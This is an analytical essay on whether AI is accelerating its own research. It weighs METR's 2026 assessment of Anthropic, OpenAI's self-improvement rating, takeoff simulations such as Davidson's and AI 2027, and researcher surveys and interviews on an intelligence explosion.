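Google's executives have made similar claims without publishing comparable measurements. According to therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected the pace to increase further over the next year.

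Both statements would be true if AI had given Google one gain followed by a few smaller ones. Outsiders can't check the size of the effect the way METR tried to for Anthropic when it assessed that company's progress in November 2026.

OpenAI went further and gave one of its models a formal rating. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, describes the safety tests of two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, but Sol did not reach that level.

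OpenAI based the rating on tests of tasks such as finding out why an experiment failed, writing faster code for its chips and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In the last test, therandomarchivist reports, Astra cut training time by 43% on average and Sol by 15%, making training 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast. As with Anthropic's code test, the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was. The rating is evidence of what Astra can do on tasks with a clear result, but OpenAI did not measure how much Astra speeds up OpenAI's own research.

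The two models also make it harder to calculate uplift from general measures of ability. Mowshowitz points out that Astra and Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but differ substantially on several other tests. If two models with nearly equal scores can differ this much in their ability to improve AI training, the rise in research effort per ECI point depends on which abilities a new model gains. The average that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from past models may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

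## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

If AI is making AI research much faster, companies' models should be improving faster than they used to, by more than growing spending can explain. Public benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but finding the cause requires data that only the companies have. In autumn 2026, METR studied a large amount of that data at Anthropic.

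### Two years of public scores

The clearest change of pace in the public record came in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The rate was fairly constant both before and after that change. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

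On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, where capability is the exponential of the ECI, a constant ECI slope means exponential growth in capability. The public frontier therefore moved from one exponential rate to a higher one and stayed there for about two years. During that time, coding agents became good enough to write most of Anthropic's code, and companies greatly increased their spending on chips. A strong feedback loop should have made the slope even steeper. The public scores are evidence against a strong loop across the industry in 2025 and early 2026, but they leave out models that companies have not released.

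Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up around 2024. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time from 2024 onwards at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* gave a doubling time of about four months in June 2026.

The time horizon can't show whether the pace has changed again since then, because METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its horizon, and the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current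 tasks. If a model's true horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 60 hours, that range covers more than six months of progress at one doubling every four months, which is enough to hide a large change of pace.

Counting discoveries avoids the problem of tests that become too easy. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

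These counts measure AI's usefulness in research more directly than benchmarks do, but the three fields don't provide equally good evidence of a feedback loop. If companies triple their spending on searches for software flaws and find twice as many, the count rises even though they find a third fewer flaws per dollar. A new mathematical proof may do nothing to improve the next AI model. Better algorithms are the most relevant, because some of them make AI cheaper to train or run.

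Even a clear jump in ability can have several causes. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed four possible explanations for the apparent acceleration:

- It could be noise, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI.
- Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models.
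- Models could be learning general skills that help them with many kinds of long tasks.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

Only the last explanation requires a feedback loop in research, and Todd doubted that it was correct. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because they didn't know how much compute Anthropic had used or what its next models could do.

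### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to both kinds of information between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of what Anthropic provided, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

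The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that software or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its staff disagreed among themselves.

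Three unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. In the document that accompanied its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration without including the newest internal models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes them. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and then a return to the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

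The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 20% higher, the same recent progress would be a 1.6-fold acceleration instead of 1.9-fold.

### What training compute can't explain

Anthropic was using more training compute every year, but that alone can't explain a faster pace. Compute that grows at a constant percentage rate adds roughly the same number of ECI points each year, so its growth would have to speed up for scores to rise faster. METR examined Anthropic's records and was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up.

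Suppose a company's score had been rising by 14 points a year and then began rising by 28. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so the extra 14 points would require roughly three more doublings a year. The factor by which compute grows each year would have to be almost nine times as large as before. That increase would be hard to miss in the company's own records.

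This also means that software progress must have sped up more than total progress did. Suppose steady growth in compute supplied 7 of the original 14 points and software supplied the other 7. If the total rises to 28 and compute still supplies 7, software has to supply 21, three times as much as before. METR finds a large acceleration surprising for a similar reason. It argues that because progress depends partly on compute and research has diminishing returns, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the overall pace.

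AI is one such input. METR guesses that it accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly helped people do research, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a factor of about 1.6 for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

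### Twice as fast, but not twice as fast because of AI

METR's 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8, and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

The next table shows the same calculation for METR's range of plausible speed-ups, and for a case in which AI caused only half of the increase.

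| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace with AI's contribution alone, if AI caused 50% of the increase | Pace with AI's contribution alone, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2.25 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

The effect of AI is smaller still if we compare today's pace with what it would be without AI's added contribution. That pace would be 1.2, and AI raises it to 2, a factor of 1.67. But AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period, so the factor would be larger if we compared today's pace with the pace without any AI assistance.

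These distinctions matter because a twofold acceleration caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

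Anthropic's later statements put it closer to the threshold. In September, it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market offering that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already met it.

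Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic would release its own analysis, including where it stands relative to the threshold.

The uncertainty is too large to reliably distinguish an effect of 1.8 from one of 2. Crossing the threshold matters for Anthropic's policy, but it doesn't suddenly make the feedback loop stronger.

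### A late effect of reasoning models?

The strongest rival explanation for the acceleration comes from nostalgebraist's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, which each sped up once, by a similar factor, about a year apart. The doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but their ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

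OpenAI's acceleration came with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same gain later. If so, most of the increase in late 2025 can be explained without AI assistance.

METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's contribution has grown since then and now accounts for most of the acceleration. Both accounts could be right if reasoning models caused the original change and AI assistance then kept the pace high as the gains from those models ran out.

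OpenAI's progress counts against the view that AI assistance alone doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI's researchers also use large numbers of coding agents, yet its released models show no second doubling. One may still appear, because unreleased models could be further ahead and AI assistance takes time to affect finished products. For now, the comparison between the two companies supports nostalgebraist's explanation more than METR's.

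Knowing how Anthropic's pace of progress has changed since October 2025 would help to separate the two explanations. A delayed gain from reasoning models should raise the pace once, while a strong feedback loop should keep raising it. METR's average of 1.9 fits either pattern. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 and stayed there, or it could have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year, in which case the current pace would be almost 50% higher than the average.

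Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line in Anthropic's public scores after the change, although there are few data points. But METR reports evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, and gives this as one reason its estimate could be too low. METR's evidence would be the most important evidence for a strong loop, but too little of it is public to judge how large or consistent the rise has been.

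### More chips for research

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips for experiments and for running AI agents. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that AI companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run models since METR's baseline period. AI agents need this compute to write code, design experiments and produce training data. Ball also reports a related objection from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

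Some of this spending is part of AI's contribution, since AI needs chips to do research. A company can get more research from AI by running more copies of the same model or by building a better one. If most of the increase comes from more copies, progress will stop speeding up once the company can no longer expand its computing budget quickly. METR's 80% doesn't show how much of AI's contribution came from better models.

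Experimental compute raises a separate problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips so that they can test more ideas. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, software progress doubles. Labour alone would have multiplied it by 1.46, and compute alone by 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the combined increase and compute for 45%.

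If METR's 80% includes both AI labour and the growth in research compute, AI labour accounts for only 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the whole acceleration. This agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half once we count the growth in research compute. The result depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute and whether METR already allowed for it, but METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve this objection.

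Tadepalli's correction matters most for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. AI could still indirectly cause research compute to grow, by making each experiment more valuable or by bringing in revenue that pays for the compute. Those effects belong to the wider economic loop, in which AI revenue buys more chips. They can sustain fast progress only as long as investors and customers can provide enough money and factories can make enough chips.

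### Benchmarks and open-ended research

All of these calculations use benchmark scores. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that such scores measure the abilities AI would need to improve itself. Companies often train models by rewarding answers that software can check, so the training tasks resemble benchmark tasks. Scores in coding and mathematics can therefore rise quickly even if models get no better at choosing research questions or noticing that an idea has failed.

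Salvaggio cites Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which agents did the engineering for two AI research projects but chose weak ideas and failed to rethink them after criticism. He also worries that many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas because they have the same training.

METR accepts that the AECI's focus on tasks with clear answers may exaggerate Anthropic's progress. But the AECI could also understate that progress, since METR notes that AI's practical effects have sometimes grown faster than the index. Salvaggio's argument is a good reason not to treat a doubled rate on benchmarks as a doubled rate of progress towards superintelligence, but it doesn't explain why scores on the same index began rising faster.

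The main reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics more than people expect, because in both fields AI can make progress by persistently trying ideas and combining results from different areas, and researchers can check whether the output works. He notes that within a few years, models went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem.

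This comparison fits AI research well when results are easy to measure, such as faster code or a lower error rate. It fits less well when researchers have to decide which experiment would settle a question, or can test an idea only in a very large training run. Salvaggio's objection is therefore strongest for that kind of research, while Patel may be right about much of the engineering.

Ball has a different reason for doubting that METR found evidence of an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which people use a technology to produce better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Metalworkers used iron tools to make more and better iron, which was weak recursion. Ball thinks METR's findings are good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

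As support for this, he says he suspects that people usually specify the "well-specified tasks". But METR uses the phrase for the kinds of task that Anthropic's models are getting better at, not for the research assignments that people give them. METR's interviews support his view better, because staff said that AI mainly assists people.

Ball's distinction also concerns how independently AI works, which is separate from how strong the feedback loop is. AI that only assists people could accelerate progress for years if each improvement made the assistance much more useful, while progress could slow even with fully autonomous AI if the difficulty of making new discoveries rose fast enough. Ball expects that weak recursion could lead to faster progress over the next year than any seen so far.

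### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included details of the data METR saw and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence for them.

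Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give competitors a "roadmap". This is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's rate of progress would be valuable to its rivals. But outsiders then can't test whether the method works as METR thinks it does.

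David Holtz, another OpenAI employee, criticized the public assessment for lacking empirical rigour. Ball attributes that lack largely to these redactions. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that a report of rapid progress could make the company look more valuable. Ball and Holtz work for a competitor, so they also have an interest in how people see Anthropic.

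These interests are not evidence that METR's conclusions are wrong. METR reached them independently and criticized Anthropic's public report for understating the acceleration. The larger problem is that METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence. If people who saw all of it could disagree, readers who see only the conclusions have little basis for choosing between explanations.

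The 1.9-fold rise in benchmark scores is METR's best-supported finding, because it comes from direct measurements and Anthropic had found a similar figure with fewer models. The finding that training compute did not grow faster is also credible, since METR saw the relevant records. The 80% share is much less well supported, because METR presents it as a guess and it depends on estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the additional help from AI.

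### Naam's four arguments

Naam wrote his case against an imminent intelligence explosion in September 2026, before METR published its findings. Smith summarizes it in four arguments:

- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability should speed it up by less than the one before.
- Faster progress therefore requires exponentially more compute and money.
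- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

METR's findings most directly challenge the last argument. Naam could still be right about the industry as a whole, because the public ECI has risen at a steady rate since 2024. But data from Anthropic's unreleased models are strong evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up, whatever the cause.

His point about short tasks is accurate for agents working alone, which still failed most half-day tasks in OpenAI's October figures. But AI can speed up a long project by doing only part of it. For progress to keep speeding up, though, AI must take over longer or different tasks.

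Naam's second argument is weaker than it appears, because the gains from better AI can grow for a while even as discoveries get harder to find. METR compared only two periods, so its result doesn't show whether those gains are still growing at Anthropic.

The argument about resources may therefore be the most important one for the next few years. Suppose a company must triple its research effort every year to maintain its current pace. If AI supplies none of that growth, an effort that costs $10 billion this year will cost $270 billion in three years. If better AI doubles the effort each year, other inputs need to grow only 1.5-fold annually, and the cost rises to about $34 billion. The loop can sustain the pace on its own only if AI supplies the whole threefold increase, and AI must supply more than that for progress to keep accelerating.

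METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its latest assessment.

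## Forecasting simulations and expert opinion

METR's outlook for Anthropic covers one company and one year. Forecasters have built simulations and surveyed experts to estimate when AI will fully take over AI research and how fast progress would be after that. Both methods depend on people's judgement about quantities that nobody has measured.

### Davidson's simulation

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the first full simulation in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI reaches and then passes human level. Davidson explains its main lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

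The simulation tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of human work, including research on chips and algorithms. Automating that research makes effective compute grow faster, and the extra economic output pays for more chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He predicts AI far better than people within another year. Progress in this model is continuous but very fast.

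The three-year figure depends heavily on Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to do all jobs than to do the first 20%. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. The transition then takes two years if AI needs 100 times as much, four years if it needs 10,000 times as much, and six years if it needs a million times as much.

If a feedback loop raises growth in the 10,000-fold case from tenfold to 30-fold a year at the halfway point, the transition takes about 3.4 years instead of four. In this example, the loop affects the length of the transition less than the guess about how far AI has to go.

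Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* implements Davidson's model and lets anyone change its parameters. Changing the parameters is a good way to find out which assumptions matter, but running the simulation many times doesn't make them more accurate.

### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and its abilities then surge. The group published separate forecasts of when the surge would start and how fast it would be.

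AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of AI research far better than a company's best engineers. One method extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length the forecasters consider sufficient for a superhuman coder. The other estimates when AI will reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to get from those tasks to real work at an AI company.

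The takeoff forecast starts from the superhuman coder. For each later stage, the forecasters used their judgement to estimate how long people would need to reach it without AI, and how much faster AI would make the work. A stage that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times as fast, or two years if AI makes it only five times as fast.

The most important choice in the time-horizon method is the shape of the curve. In the exponential version, every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date.

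The next table shows the effect of this percentage in a simplified case. The horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes five months, and the target is 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to reach 1,024 hours | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 63 | never |
| Equal | 50 | never |
| 5% shorter | 40 | 100 |
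| 10% shorter | 33 | 50 |
| 20% shorter | 22 | 25 |

The starting point also matters much less when the curve accelerates. Suppose today's AI had a horizon of 3.5 seconds instead of an hour, about a thousand times shorter. If every doubling took the same time, AI would reach the target in month 100 instead of month 50. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach the target in month 44 instead of month 33.

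Each run of the simulation uses a randomly selected curve, with probabilities that the forecasters set. If the only uncertainty in the example were whether doublings are equal or each is 10% shorter than the one before, a 40% chance of the accelerating curve would give a median of 50 months. Raising that chance to 60% would cut the median to 33 months, even with no new evidence about AI.

### Titotal's critique and the revisions

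In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the case for the forecast's accelerating curve is conceptually weak and that the forecasters didn't properly check the curve against past data. Titotal also objects that the "exponential" version isn't really exponential, because its code speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

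*The practical value of flawed models* largely agrees about the accelerating curve. Its author had already found the curve suspicious while experimenting with the code and had set its probability to about zero.

There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration in METR's time horizon. Perfect reliability on METR's tasks would mean an infinite horizon, so if AI gets that far, the horizon must eventually rise faster than any exponential. But an accelerating horizon isn't in itself evidence of a strong feedback loop, because the acceleration would follow from how METR defines the horizon and could happen without AI contributing anything to AI research.

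Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's article for errors before publication. The forecasters accepted that their model was imperfect but considered it the "least bad" one available. They thought publishing it was better than giving dates without the reasoning, and that it let people like titotal find the mistakes. They also stressed that 2027 was a plausible year for the events in the scenario, not their median forecast.

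Titotal's main concern was that people were making major life decisions based on a model with neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good fit to data. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomes the critique but thinks titotal is sometimes too strict about matching past data. He has a point, since a feedback loop that has only just started would have had little effect on that data. But if past data can't test the model's curve, the curve needs a better theoretical justification, which titotal found it lacked.

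The forecasters' revisions show how much the dates depend on the model. In April 2025, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. After he updated the model in May, the median was 2029 and the interval ran to 2052. Titotal, who wrote most of the critique before seeing the updated version, thought it fixed some problems but most of the objections still applied.

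The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the improvements moved the group's median date for full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI automates AI research, and the modelling changes affected the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. If a few months of work on the equations can move the date by several years, the original forecast's interval is more informative than its median.

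### Whether researchers accept the argument

Surveys don't require choosing equations, although each respondent may rely on an equally uncertain model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023 and asked some of the respondents one question about the intelligence explosion.

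In a survey reported by AI Impacts, 299 people assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of these, 9% thought the argument was "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 20% thought it "likely", 24% gave it about an even chance, and the other 47% thought it unlikely.

The researchers were divided, with more doubtful than convinced. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so it doesn't measure whether they expected that to happen. It also covers all technology, including better and more plentiful chips, so someone could agree with the argument and still think that a loop based only on software would die out.

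AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey probably under-represents staff at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

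The wording of the questions also strongly affected the answers in this survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year difference suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast.

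*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that people who are optimistic about a field's potential are more likely to work in it.

### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

A forecasting question is harder to misread if it has a date and a definite threshold. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have very accurate records in forecasting tournaments, usually on other subjects.

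Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year for two years to meet the threshold. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

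METR then asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached various milestones. When participants assumed that AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concludes that this milestone resolves most of the disagreement between the groups. Assuming that AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks had little effect on the forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

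The experts thought that if a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical, even under that condition. Their disagreement is therefore close to the central question of how much progress speeds up once AI does the research.

The median of the 8 experts' answers is the average of the middle two, so one person changing their answer can move it noticeably. Only four or five of the experts had a research background in machine learning or a related area. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and METR found signs that they interpreted the definitions differently. For example, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas, while superforecasters were split on this.

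The threshold also doesn't require a strong feedback loop. Larger budgets for chips count towards effective compute, although both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster. And a one-time gain from automation could triple the pace for two years and then run out.

### What researchers say in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

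This near-agreement is less impressive because participants were told that an intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining process that leads to exponential growth in AI capabilities. Exponential growth doesn't require the rising growth rate of a strong loop.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that could meaningfully contribute to developing the best models, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. They also said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work, whereas some academics said raising them could damage a researcher's reputation. More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to join these companies.

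The split had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected self-improvement to be gradual and thought it was already happening.

Participants on both sides identified similar constraints. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Kirgis and colleagues later gave this concern some support with an experiment in which agents chose poor ideas.

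The participants' reasons are more useful than the number who held each position. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 accepted. The researchers found some of them through personal contacts and recruited others because they had written about self-improvement. They also used Anthropic's Claude to classify participants' positions for some of the comparisons.

### A case from more than 20 researchers

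In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published an assessment by more than 20 researchers. The researchers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They also include Eth and Davidson, whose model of the software loop is part of the evidence.

Their most confident prediction is that AI is on track to do most AI research and development work within a few years, and possibly all of it. They tentatively extrapolate from METR's time horizons that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They consider an intelligence explosion possible and consistent with the evidence, but they don't give it a probability. They accept that the productivity gains from AI are still below the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

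They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day. If an AI uses about 500,000 tokens for a day of research, as in tests on RE-Bench, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the AI of 2026, and it leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

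They also calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They take an average λ of 1.40 and an average 1 − φ of 1.01 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This speed depends on an unusually high λ. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The earlier studies that Erdil and colleagues cite found that doubling the number of researchers makes progress less than twice as fast. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 44 months instead of 17.

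An intelligence explosion might also never happen. The 90% ranges for r in the three areas start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07. Two of these are below 1, so the data in those areas are compatible with a loop that dies out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.

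### Interests and independence

Some of these authors and respondents work for companies that gain customers and investors when people expect rapid progress. Researchers who study the dangers of an intelligence explosion have a professional interest in others taking it seriously, and academics who have publicly dismissed it have an interest in being proved right. But Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require AI companies to report on their automated research and consider limiting its growth. Those measures would be costly for OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why people from both companies signed the paper.

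Portfolio reports that the heads of leading AI companies expect much more progress than the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Company heads have a strong interest in optimism, but they also see unreleased models and internal data, so the gap doesn't show who is right.

A larger problem is that everyone relies on the same few facts. Chan and colleagues base much of their case on work by Cunningham and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. Several of these researchers also commented on each other's drafts. Their agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation.

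Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The survey's 299 responses are equivalent to about ten independent opinions if the correlation between respondents' opinions is 0.1, and to about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured this correlation for opinions about an intelligence explosion, but it is probably substantial, since most respondents know the same arguments and almost none have seen the AI companies' internal data.

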